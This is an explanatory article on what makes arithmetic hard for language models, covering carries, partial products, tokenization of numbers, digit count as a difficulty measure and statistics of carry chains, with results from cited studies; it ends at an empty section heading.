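# What makes arithmetic hard for language models: digit count, carries, partial products and tokenization

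## How addition, multiplication and number tokens work

A large language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece, emitting one, and repeating. It has no built-in adder. Some products let the model call a calculator or run a script, but without such tools it has only the arithmetic skill it gained in training, which is uneven. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave plain two-number additions to seven systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The six that answered without running code all became markedly less accurate as the numbers grew longer, although models from two of those companies had already won medals at international mathematics competitions.

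Researchers keep returning to arithmetic partly because a few lines of code can generate as many new problems as they want, along with the exact answer and every intermediate step. A wrong digit therefore often shows which step failed. The usual way to make the problems harder is to lengthen the operands, the numbers to add or multiply. *Digit count*, or length, is the number of decimal digits in each operand. Adding a digit changes several things at once, and working through the school methods step by step helps show which ones.

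### Adding in columns

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) gives the example 147 + 255. The school method lines up the two numbers by their last digits and adds each column from right to left. In the units column, 7 and 5 make 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. In the tens column, 4 and 5 make 9, and the carried 1 brings that to 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. In the hundreds column, 1 and 2 plus the carried 1 make 4, so the answer is 402.

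| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand digits | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 7, 5 |
| Raw column sum | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Incoming carry | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Full column sum | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Digit written | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Carry sent left | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The *raw column sum* is the sum of the operand digits in a column, and the *full column sum* is the raw sum plus the incoming carry. When the full sum is divided by ten, the remainder is the digit to write and the whole-number part of the quotient is the carry for the next column. With two operands the full sum never exceeds 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1.

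A *carry chain* is a run of adjacent columns that each send a carry to the next. Here, the units and tens columns form a chain of length two. The tens column has a raw sum of 9, so it carries only because it receives a carry. A carry that passes through one or more such columns is a *cascade*.

A *borderline column* has a full sum of 9 or 10, so an error of one can change whether it carries. Bie and colleagues call this a "close carry". Every column with a raw sum of 9 is borderline, whether or not a carry comes in. A column holding 6 and 4 with no incoming carry is also borderline, but no cascade passes through it.

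A column's *carry potential* describes how close it comes to receiving a different carry. It is the sum of everything to the right of the column, expressed in units of that column. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, that is 47 + 55 = 102, or 1.02 hundreds. The raw sums give the same figure, 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02. The whole-number part of the potential is the incoming carry, and *The Shape of Addition* (2026) builds a model of carry errors on this relation. The potential here is only just above 1. If the second operand were 252, it would be 0.99 and no carry would arrive.

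Column addition works only if digits with the same place value line up. If 147 is shifted one place to the left, 147 + 255 becomes 1,470 + 255 = 1,725. An answer that matches a shifted sum like this is a *misalignment error*, and it can happen even if every column is added correctly.

### Multiplying in rows

Multiplication has more steps than addition. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) gives the example 47 × 36. The school method multiplies 47 by each digit of 36 in turn, starting with the 6. 6 × 7 is 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. 6 × 4 is 24, and adding the carried 4 makes 28, so the first row is 282. Multiplying 47 by 3 the same way gives 141, but the 3 stands for 30, so the second row moves one place to the left and counts as 1,410. The two rows add up to 1,692.

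Each row is a *partial product*, which is one factor times a single digit of the other, before the final addition. (Balter and colleagues include the place value and write 47 × 30 for the lower row, which adds a zero at the end.) The rows are built from *digit products*, one for every pairing of a digit from one factor with a digit from the other. Here they are 7 × 6, 4 × 6, 7 × 3 and 4 × 3. An n-digit by m-digit multiplication has n times m digit products, so going from two-digit to three-digit factors increases the count from four to nine, whereas the same step in addition increases the number of operand columns from two to three.

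Carries occur both when forming each row and when adding the rows, and they can be larger than 1. The digit products can also be added directly by column, without forming rows, which is how *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) calculates carry potential for multiplication. In 99 × 99, the tens column then holds 81 + 81 = 162. The 8 carried from the units column brings this to 170, so 17 is carried to the hundreds. Another multiplication with the same digit count can take very little work. Bolton and colleagues contrast 40 × 22 = 880, which needs no carries, with 99 × 55 = 5,445, which needs carries from three columns.

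### Writing the answer from the front

The column method finds the units digit first and the leading digit last, but a language model writes the leading digit first. Baeumel and colleagues consider this mismatch the root cause of models' difficulty with addition. It could matter because a small change in the last digit of an operand can change the first digit of the answer. For example, 147 + 252 is 399, but 147 + 253 is 400, so adding one to an operand changes all three digits.

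In most sums, the leading digit can be worked out from the first two columns. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the hundreds column receives a carry whatever the units are. The leading digit depends on columns further to the right only when the digits in the second column add up to 9.

A language model produces each piece of output in one *forward pass*, a single run of the network from input to output. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) stress that the computation a piece of output requires has to be complete by the end of its pass. They trained small networks from scratch on three-digit sums, first with the digits of every number reversed, so that no digit of the answer depended on a later one, and then in ordinary digit order. In both cases they used a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal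 activity, to look for the second answer digit just before the network wrote the first. For networks that handled numbers one digit at a time, the probe was right 29% of the time in ordinary order and 11% in reversed order, with chance at about 10%. So the networks did some work on later columns when the first digit required it, though the probe recovered only part of the result.

Simply asking an existing model to write its answers backwards made it less accurate in one test. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared forward and backward answers at three successive training stages of one small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Writing backwards lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 22.7% at the earliest stage, from 78.7% to 43.8% at the next, and from 85.9% to 56.9% in the finished model. The forward and backward samples contained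 different sums, but that hardly explains drops of 29 to 59 points. Presumably the unfamiliar format hurts accuracy more than the easier order of calculation helps.

### Tokens

The pieces of text that a model reads and writes are *tokens*. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into items from a fixed vocabulary before the model receives it, and the model's output comes from the same vocabulary. A common word is often one token. A number may be one token or several, depending on the tokenizer. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, illustrate this with the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Here it is under three ways of splitting, with spaces marking the boundaries:

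| Splitting | First operand | Second operand | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 | 3 5 2 9 4 5 6 | 1 1 8 3 1 5 3 6 |
| Left grouping | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| Right grouping | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

*Left grouping* splits a number into three-digit tokens starting from the first digit and leaves any remainder at the end. *Right grouping* starts from the last digit and leaves any remainder at the front, as the commas do in 8,302,080. Both groupings and single-digit tokens occur in practice. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use single digits, while newer Llama versions have a token for every number of up to three digits.

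With right grouping, the example splits into three small sums: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. (Sums generally have carries between tokens, but this one has none.) Left grouping is messier because the answer is one digit longer than the operands, so its token boundaries fall in different places. The first token of the first operand, 830, counts ten-thousands, while the first token of the answer, 118, counts hundred-thousands.

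The place value of a left-grouped token also depends on how long the number is. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into Llama 3.1, notes that length likewise affects where a digit, counted from the right, falls within a token. The units digit of a seven-digit number has its own token, but in a six-digit number it is the last digit of a three-digit token. A model has to account for this to line up two numbers of different lengths.

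How a tokenizer splits numbers also determines how much of the answer the model must produce in one forward pass. For 347 + 231 = 578, Baeumel and colleagues count eight input tokens and three output tokens when each digit is a token. When each number is a single token, they count four input tokens and one output token, so the model must compute all three digits of 578 at once. They also surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers.

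### What a typical test looks like

The standard test is to choose a digit count, draw both operands at random from all numbers of that length, and compare the model's answer with the exact one. Bie and colleagues did this for every length from 1 to 100, with 100 problems per length, drawing each d-digit operand uniformly from 10^(d−1) to 10^d − 1. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses operands of equal length and plots the fraction of correct answers against that length. Very short numbers don't require sampling. Bolton and colleagues tested all 8,100 pairs of two-digit factors, then drew 3,000 of the 810,000 three-digit pairs.

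Some researchers control more than the digit count. Dalton wrote 128 addition problems at each digit count, half of which follow set carry patterns, such as no carries or a carry through every column. Balter and colleagues build factors from templates that fix the positions of the zeros.

The wording of the prompt also matters. An *answer-only* prompt asks for the result immediately. Bie and colleagues used "What is A + B? Write just the answer," while Bolton and colleagues gave the models only the problem up to the equals sign and cut the reply off after ten tokens. In *written working*, the model sets down intermediate steps before the answer. Dalton's prompt for this adds "Solve the problem step by step." For 147 + 255, one line of working might be "Tens: 4 + 5 + carry 1 = 10; write 0 and carry 1." The model can then work from right to left, as taught in school, and copy out the finished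 answer from left to right. Reasoning models may do this even with an answer-only prompt, because they produce intermediate text, often hidden from the user, before they reply.

Researchers nearly always score arithmetic by *exact-match accuracy*, the share of problems in which every digit of the answer is right. They differ slightly on what counts as the answer. Bie and colleagues remove commas and accept a reply if any number in it is correct. If the true sum is 1234, "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" passes, but "1 234", with a space, fails. Exact match gives no credit for near misses. Qwen3.5-2B, one of the models Bolton and colleagues tested, got 56.4% of its multiplications exactly right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average.

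Counting an answer as correct only if every digit is right lowers accuracy on longer answers, even when the individual digits are no harder. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each digit right, regardless of the problem or the other digits, it would get about 90% of ten-digit answers right and about 37% of hundred-digit answers.

Accuracy that falls as digit count rises could have several causes. Longer random operands have more columns to get right, and roughly half of those columns carry, so there are also more carries. A long carry chain or a borderline column becomes more likely. In multiplication, the number of digit products grows with the square of the length. When digits are grouped into tokens from the left, each extra digit shifts the place value of every full token, and lengths divisible by three leave no shorter token at the end. Sampling longer random operands changes all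 of these together, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether digit count adds difficulty in its own right or through one of these other changes.

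## Digit count as a measure of difficulty

Digit count is an appealing measure of difficulty because it is a single number that anyone can set. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of algebraic reasoning with nine scales of difficulty, defines one scale as the largest digit count among the operands and uses multiplications with 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 15 digits. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise divides the problems it gives GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 into in-domain and out-of-domain operand lengths. Both designs rest on the idea that longer problems are harder. The simplest argument for this is that errors accumulate as problems get longer.

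### How errors add up over columns

Adding two d-digit numbers takes d column sums. If a model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and a single slip spoils the answer, then

accuracy = (1 − p)^d

Bie and colleagues credit this formula to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who posted it in 2023 as a general point about language models. With p = 0.005, or one error in every 200 columns, a model would look nearly flawless on the numbers people usually add, but its accuracy would fall to about 95% at 10 digits, 90% at 20, 78% at 50 and 61% at 100.

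Under exact-match scoring, one slip makes the whole answer wrong, unless a second slip cancels it. The assumption that p is constant is much less plausible, because it implies that a column holding 2 and 3 is as hard as one holding 4 and 5 with an incoming carry. However, ranking problems by length requires only that an extra column never makes a sum easier.

Even a good fit to the formula wouldn't explain why columns fail. According to Bie and colleagues, about 20% of the columns in random sums are borderline. A model that erred only in those columns, 2.5% of the time, would average 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005 errors per column over random operands, so its accuracy would fall along practically the same curve as before. But a 20-digit sum with no borderline columns would always come out right, while one with ten would fail 22% of the time, even though the two are equally difficult when measured by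 digit count.

For random operands, these are typical values of the other things that grow with length:

| Digits per operand | Columns that carry | Borderline columns | Three-digit tokens per operand | Digits in the answer | Possible sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 5 | about 2 | 4 | 10 or 11 | 8.1 × 10^19 |
| 20 | about 10 | about 4 | 7 | 20 or 21 | 8.1 × 10^39 |
| 100 | about 50 | about 20 | 34 | 100 or 101 | 8.1 × 10^199 |

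A model might do worse on longer numbers simply because its training text covers a smaller share of the possible sums. There are only 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, so the text could easily contain all of them many times over, but it can contain only a tiny fraction of the sums of two ten-digit numbers.

Digit count is an even looser measure of difficulty for multiplication. Multiplying an eight-digit number by a one-digit number takes 8 single-digit multiplications, while multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64. If difficulty is measured only by the number of digits in the larger operand, the two problems are equally hard.

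Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that (1 − p)^d is the wrong curve and fits measured accuracy poorly. They start instead from attention, the mechanism a network uses to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. At each step of an addition, only a few digits matter. Slight errors in attention let the rest of the text interfere, and the interference builds up as the text gets longer. Once it passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. In this account, a longer number makes an error more likely in every column, as well as adding more columns.

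Their formula has two adjustable quantities. One is a noise rate r, and the other is q, roughly the number of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong. Accuracy at length d is the probability that the sum of q squared standard normal variables stays below q/(rd²). If q is 2, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rd²)). Choosing r so that both formulas give 90% at 20 digits shows how far apart they are elsewhere:

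| Digits | (1 − p)^d, p = 0.005 | 1 − exp(−1/(rd²)), r = 0.00107 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 78% | 31% |
| 100 | 61% | 9% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts and three models that reason before they answer. When the task was to add two numbers of equal length, the formula fit the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. It did not fit those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were erratic until the prompt specified an algorithm. Under either formula, accuracy never rises as the numbers get longer, so if either were right, sorting random problems by digit count would, on average, sort them by difficulty.

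### The measured decline

Bie and colleagues gave sums of up to 100 digits to Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. No other prompt they tried gave significantly better accuracy than the one that asked only for the answer. They graded leniently, so chatty or oddly formatted replies can't account for many of the failures.

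Most of the six models that worked without code already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The version with code usually computed the sum with a short Python script. Smaller models can start to lose accuracy at much lower digit counts. Dalton found that the small Olmo model was 97.7% to 99.6% accurate on two-digit sums and less accurate on four- and six-digit sums.

The broad trend is real, but many of the errors behind it don't look like independent mistakes in single columns. Some models in the test by Bie and colleagues often gave answers at least 50% longer than the correct one, sometimes thousands of digits long. Others made misalignment errors, which can make most of the answer wrong at once. When Bie and colleagues fitted the compounding formula, they counted only borderline columns in the exponent.

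Newer models stay accurate on much longer numbers. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) compared ten language models with his own arithmetic system on 220 preregistered problems. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of 2- to 20-digit numbers, with 20 problems at each length. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. These three models made all their errors on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

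Claude Opus 5.5 answered 19 out of 20 problems correctly at 300 digits and 17 out of 20 at 1,000. Both scores fit the compounding formula with a slip rate of about one column in 6,000, thirty times lower than the p = 0.005 used above. But with only 20 problems at each length, the standard error at 17 out of 20 is 8 percentage points. Even a perfect 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, so these tests can't show that the models never fail at 100 digits.

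A constant slip rate per column can fit a model's scores even when most of its failures have another cause. In Mohsenvand's results, Mistral Large 4 solved 20, 20, 14, 7 and 0 of the 20 sums at the five lengths. Its 7 out of 20 at 300 digits corresponds to a slip rate of 0.35% per column, which would predict only 3% at 1,000 digits, consistent with its score of zero there. Yet Mohsenvand reports that Mistral and the other four open-weight models mostly failed by using up their allowance of 32,768 output tokens. Longer sums take more tokens, so length still contributes indirectly, but a model that runs out of tokens hasn't necessarily added any column wrongly.

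Mohsenvand let models write out a long calculation, whereas Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer. This difference makes it hard to say how much the models themselves have improved since the tests by Bie and colleagues. A fair comparison would need the same prompt and limits.

*LLM Mental Math*, an informal test of multiplication updated in June 2026, gives each model five tries at each of seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right, while Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10. The test is weak evidence about the effect of digit count because it has only one problem at each step. The last problem is also an unusual choice because the digits of its factors run in order and their product may well appear in training text.

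### Accuracy that rises with length

Bie and colleagues report that models are sometimes better at sums with longer numbers, which shouldn't happen with random sums if digit count ranked problems correctly by difficulty. Much of this could be noise. With 100 problems per length and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two neighbouring lengths is 5.7 points.

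With p = 0.005, the compounding formula gives a drop of only 0.4 points per extra digit around that level, so a model that followed it exactly would seem to improve at about 47% of the steps from one length to the next. We should therefore expect a jagged curve even if every extra digit makes the problems slightly harder.

Averaging over ten neighbouring lengths, as Bie and colleagues do for their trend lines, reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points. The formula predicts a drop of about 4 points from one block of ten lengths to the next, so a reversal between blocks would be rare. A rise that lasts over many lengths or recurs at regular intervals deserves more attention than an isolated one.

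GPT-5 is significantly more accurate when the digit count is a multiple of three, which Bie and colleagues link to how its tokenizer groups digits. Going from 98 to 99 digits therefore tends to make a random sum easier for this model, even though it adds a column. Digit count ranks the difficulty of such sums incorrectly, and sampling noise doesn't explain the error.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) turned this expectation into a formal test in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* They argue that a perfectly learned method of addition would work equally well at every length, and an imperfect one would fail more often as the number of steps grows, so accuracy should not rise with length in either case. Their 100,000 problems include every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, pairs of equal-length numbers with 3 to 20 digits, and other large numbers up to 2^64. They told models to think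 step by step, whereas Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer.

Yan and colleagues report that overall accuracy was often high, up to 99.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but many models got worse at 4 to 6 digits, recovered at 8 to 10 and then declined again. They take this as evidence that the models use memorized patterns and habits specific to certain lengths, rather than one general method.

The detailed figures they give for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, are less clear-cut. The last column here is the value of p that the compounding formula would need to produce each accuracy:

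| Digits | Accuracy | Implied error rate per column |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 98.95% | 0.35% |
| 5 | 91.4% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 79.2% | 2.6% |
| 13 | 79.0% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 67.9% | 2.4% |
| 19 | 51.5% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 57.7% | 2.7% |

No single value of p comes close to fitting all of these results. The implied rate is nine times higher at five digits than at two, yet accuracy barely falls between 9 and 13 digits. That plateau conflicts with the compounding formula, though not with the rule that accuracy must never rise. This model also doesn't show the recovery at 8 to 10 digits. Its accuracy falls from 86.5% at seven digits to 79.2% at nine.

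Accuracy rises sharply only from 19 to 20 digits, and the choice of operands may be the reason. Since 2^64 is about 1.8 × 10^19, every 20-digit operand in the dataset starts with 1, and its second digit is at most 8. The leading column is always 1 + 1, so it never carries. These sums are a narrow and probably easy subset of all 20-digit sums. Accuracy also jumped at 20 digits, from 56.5% to 68.0%, in Yan and colleagues' everyday-language version of the sums, which fits this explanation.

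Even a real rise in accuracy at higher digit counts wouldn't have to come from memorized patterns. GPT-5's cycle suggests that the way digits are grouped into tokens can make some longer numbers easier, and several of the models Yan and colleagues tested also use multi-digit tokens. Checking that accuracy never rises with digit count is therefore a good test of whether digit count ranks problems by difficulty, but a less reliable test of whether a model has learned addition.

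Yan and colleagues also replaced the digits with letters and gave the models an addition table for them. Accuracy was far lower but fell more steadily with length. In one set of results, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.4% on numbers of 1 to 3 symbols, 24.3% on 4 to 6, 9.4% on 7 to 9 and 3.7% on 10 to 12. The compounding formula with p = 0.255 gives close to the same figures at the middle of each range: 55%, 23%, 9% and 4%. This may mean that column slips compound this simply once a model can't rely on familiar numbers, but the match may also be luck, since another set of results in the same paper has Qwen2.5-7B at 29.1% and 0.07% in the first two ranges.

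### Longer numbers that are no harder, and the reverse

Digit count also doesn't reflect which digits a number contains. In a December 2024 student project, *Characterizing arithmetic length generalization performance in large language models*, Rai, Peddaputha and Gupta multiplied the values in school word problems by powers of ten. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B handled numbers like 480000 about as well as 48, but had trouble with numbers like 48346, which has one digit fewer than 480000.

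Rai and colleagues attribute this to the number of different digits, but their example doesn't support that very well, because 480000 has three different digits and 48346 has four. The numbers differ more in how many nonzero digits they have, with two in 480000 and five in 48346. Trailing zeros also leave columns with little or nothing to add, and columns where both numbers have trailing zeros can't produce a carry. Any of these could explain why the longer number is easier.

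In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) instead made numbers longer without changing their value. "OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data. He trained a tiny one-layer network on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, such as 49+07=056. These sums contain every pair of digits, with and without an incoming carry, so training covered every kind of column that longer addition needs.

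He then wrote the same sums with one more zero in front of each number, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056. A separate test used real three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds column. For comparison, he also trained a version of the network on both layouts of the small sums. Each result is an average over five training runs:

| Test | Example | Trained on the two-digit layout | Trained on both layouts |
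|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 49+07=056 | 92.0% | 58.9% |
| Same sums, longer layout | 049+007=0056 | 0.08% | 44.3% |
| Real three-digit sums, no carry into the hundreds | 241+320=0561 | 0.02% | 0% |

The longer layout doesn't change the values or the carries, yet accuracy drops sharply. Compounding errors across columns can't explain a drop that large. If the 92% accuracy came from independent errors in two columns, a third column would lower it only to about 88%.

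The network had probably learned what to do with a digit at a particular place in the text, and the extra zeros shifted the digits. Four alternative designs, three that treated position differently and one that had no position information, all stayed below 0.1% accuracy on the longer layout. Training on both layouts raised this to 44.3%, but with much lower accuracy on the original layout. The improvement doesn't show that the network had learned to handle new lengths, because it had practised these same sums in the longer layout during training.

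The network also had trouble adding three-digit numbers, even without a carry into the hundreds. In training, the hundreds digit of the answer had only ever been 0 or 1, depending on whether the tens column carried. Shintani found that the network still used that position to mark a carry and did not add the hundreds digits. The extra length caused this failure by introducing a new place value to add, not by creating more opportunities for error.

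A large language model has seen numbers of many lengths in its training text, so a few leading zeros would probably affect it much less. Shintani's result is best read as showing that written length alone can cause failures, at least in a small network with narrow training.

He also tested the effect of carries on three-digit sums. After further training aimed at the remaining errors, a one-layer network got 54.1% of sums right when no carry entered the hundreds column, 70.0% when one did, and 58.5% when a carry entered the thousands. In a larger two-layer network, the corresponding figures were much closer together, at 73.3%, 75.3% and 71.6%. Sums with a carry into the hundreds were the easiest for both networks, but the order may be different in other models because the extra training included examples designed to correct carry errors.

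## Counting carries and measuring carry chains

Carries are the only way one column of an addition affects another. Each extra digit in a random sum adds about half a carry on average, so a model that fails on longer numbers may really be failing at carries. But two sums with the same number of digits can differ greatly in the number and position of their carries, and researchers have measured these differences in various ways.

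The *carry count* is the number of columns that produce a carry. The *longest carry chain* is the largest number of adjacent columns that all produce one. The length of a cascade is the number of columns with a raw sum of 9 that the carry passes through, not counting the column where it began.

### Telling the measures apart

Rearranging the digits of the numbers being added can change the length of the longest carry chain without changing the number of carries. In 1616 + 1515 = 3131, the units and hundreds columns carry. In 1166 + 1155 = 2321, the units and tens columns carry. Both sums have two carries, but only the second has two in a row.

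A cascade runs through columns whose digits add up to 9, which carry only if they receive a carry. In 5678 + 6789 = 12,467, every column has a raw sum above 10 and would carry without help from the right, so there is a chain of four but no cascade. In 4445 + 5555 = 10,000, only the units column carries unaided. The other three have raw sums of 9, so this chain of four contains a cascade through three columns. Lowering the first number by one gives 4444 + 5555 = 9,999, which has no carries.

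| Sum | Raw column sums | Carry count | Longest chain | Longest cascade | Longest run of nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1616 + 1515 | 2, 11, 2, 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1166 + 1155 | 2, 2, 11, 11 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5678 + 6789 | 11, 13, 15, 17 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4445 + 5555 | 9, 9, 9, 10 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4444 + 5555 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The last column of the table is there because papers define "carry chain" differently. Dalton counts consecutive carries. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of language models that can fill in missing tokens in any order, counts consecutive columns with a raw sum of 9, whether or not a carry reaches them. By that definition, 4444 + 5555 has the longest chain in the table and 5678 + 6789 has none. By Dalton's, the reverse is true. We therefore need to know which definition a paper uses to interpret a claim that accuracy falls with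 chain length.

There is reason to expect cascades to be harder than other chains, because a carry in a cascade can depend on digits several columns away. In 5678 + 6789, the digits in the column immediately to the right are enough to determine whether a carry arrives, but in 4445 + 5555, the first digit of the answer depends on the units column, four places away.

How much carry chains matter depends on the order in which the model writes the digits. *The Confidence Shortcut* points out that if the units digit comes first, each answer digit reveals the next carry. Where the operand digits sum to 9, a written 0 means a carry came through and a written 9 means none did, so the model doesn't need to trace the carry back to its origin.

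A model that writes the leading digit first has to trace the carry to get that digit, but it can then infer the remaining carries from the digits it has already written. The 1 in 10,000 means that the thousands column carried. That column's raw sum is 9, so it must have received a carry, and its digit is 0. The same reasoning gives the next digit, and the one after it. Most of the difficulty of a cascade therefore falls on the first digit. A longer cascade requires looking further ahead, but it doesn't have to add a new chance of error at every column, so a model that works this way would not lose accuracy steadily as the chain grew.

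### What random sums contain

Moj (2026), in *Cascade-free sequences, dispersion index, and state avoidance for stateful digit-wise operations*, sorts pairs of digits into three classes, according to what happens to an incoming carry. Of the 100 possible pairs in ordinary decimal addition:

- 45 add up to 10 or more, so the column carries whatever comes in;
- 10 add up to 9, so the column passes on an incoming carry;
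- 45 add up to 8 or less, so the column stops it.

With random digits, a column therefore carries by itself with probability 0.45, passes a carry on with probability 0.10 and stops it with probability 0.45. Let c(k) be the probability that column k, counted from the right, sends a carry. Nothing enters the units column, so c(0) = 0. After that,

c(k) = 0.45 + 0.10 × c(k−1)

This gives 0.45 for the units column, 0.495 for the tens and 0.4995 for the hundreds. The general solution is c(k) = ½(1 − 10^−k), which is very close to one half from the third column on.

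The same result follows from a symmetry. The last k columns produce a carry when the numbers formed by the last k digits add up to at least 10^k. Replacing every digit d with 9 − d turns each total above 10^k − 1 into one equally far below it, so totals above and below 10^k − 1 are equally common. The total is exactly 10^k − 1 only when the two digits in every column add up to 9. This happens in a fraction 10^−k of cases, and half of the remaining cases produce a carry.

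*Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (Diaconis and Fulman, 2008) gives a version of the formula for any number of operands and any base. It builds on a 1997 article by John Holte, who treated carries as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. For two long numbers, half of all columns carry in any base. With three numbers, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2, with long-run probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Adding a third operand thus raises the share of columns that carry from one half to five sixths.

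The expected number of carries when adding two d-digit decimal numbers is the sum of c(1) to c(d), or ½(d − (1 − 10^−d)/9). At 20 digits this is 9.94. Test operands usually can't start with zero, which makes the leading column carry about 60% of the time and raises the average to 10.05. The standard deviation is about 2.5, so most random 20-digit sums have between 7 and 13 carries, and well under 1% have fewer than four.

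Carries in neighbouring columns are nearly independent. A column carries with probability 0.55 if it receives a carry and 0.45 if it doesn't. A carry chain therefore continues into the next column slightly more than half the time, and the longest chain in a random 20-digit sum is typically about four columns long.

Cascades are much rarer. A cascade through at least two columns needs one column that carries by itself, followed on its left by two columns that each have a raw sum of 9. The probability of that at a given place is 0.45 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0045. A 20-digit sum has 18 places where such a cascade could start, so the expected number is 18 × 0.0045 = 0.081. The expected number of cascades through at least m columns in a d-digit sum is (d − m) × 0.45 × 0.1^m.

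| Digits | Expected carries | Typical longest chain | Cascades through 1 or more columns | Through 2 or more | Through 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 5 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.036 | 0.003 |
| 20 | about 10 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| 100 | about 50 | 6 or 7 | 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.044 |

Moj also counts the sums that have no cascade of any length. Let a(L) be the number of cascade-free sums with L columns, where a(0) = 1 and a(1) = 100. We can extend a cascade-free sum by placing any of the 100 digit pairs on its left. We then have to remove the cases in which a column that passes carries on lands directly after one that carries by itself. There are 10 × 45 = 450 of these for each cascade-free sum two columns shorter, so

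a(L) = 100 × a(L−1) − 450 × a(L−2)

This gives 9,550 out of 10,000 two-column sums with no cascade, but only about 40% of 20-column sums. Most random 20-digit sums therefore contain a cascade, though it almost always passes through a single column.

A model that cannot handle cascades through two or more columns could still get about 92% of random 20-digit sums right, and about 64% of random 100-digit sums. Lengthening random operands, the usual way to make a test harder, hardly tests cascades. A test with 100 random problems at each length, like the one Bie and colleagues ran, would contain on average about eight cascades through two or more columns at 20 digits, and less than one through three or more.

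Long cascades are rare in random sums, so researchers have to construct them to study them. *The Confidence Shortcut* uses 10,000 random 32-digit sums and a controlled series with 500 sums for each minimum run of nines, including runs of 4, 12, 20, 24 and 28 columns. Only about 26 of the 10,000 random sums would have a run of four or more, and a run of twelve or more occurs about once in 50 billion random sums.

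### Four studies of carries

Researchers have compared the effects of carry patterns on people and on several kinds of network. In *Simulating Problem Difficulty in Arithmetic Cognition Through Dynamic Connectionist Models* (2019), Cho, Lim and colleagues timed students doing mental addition. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), Jelassi, Wu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on short sums and tested them on long ones. Singh and Strouse sorted GPT-3.5's results by carry count, and Dalton wrote problems with specific carry patterns for Olmo-3-7B.

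| Study | Who or what added | Sums | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 90 students, without writing | 4-digit binary numbers, 10 sums for each carry count from 0 to 4 | Response time rose with every added carry |
| Jelassi and colleagues | A network trained on numbers of up to 5 digits | 20-digit sums, 57% correct overall | Almost all failures had at least three carries and two in a row, and higher values made no further difference |
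| Singh and Strouse | GPT-3.5 | Random sums of 7- to 9-digit numbers | No trend with carry count |
| Dalton | Three training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 2-, 4- and 6-digit sums with set carry patterns | 96.8–100% on full-length chains, 65.6–73.8% on sums that suggest carries but have no long chain |

These results appear to contradict one another, and much of the conflict comes from how the studies were designed. Depending on the study, more carries make a sum harder, make it harder only up to a point, make no difference, or coincide with the highest accuracy.

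### Response times in people

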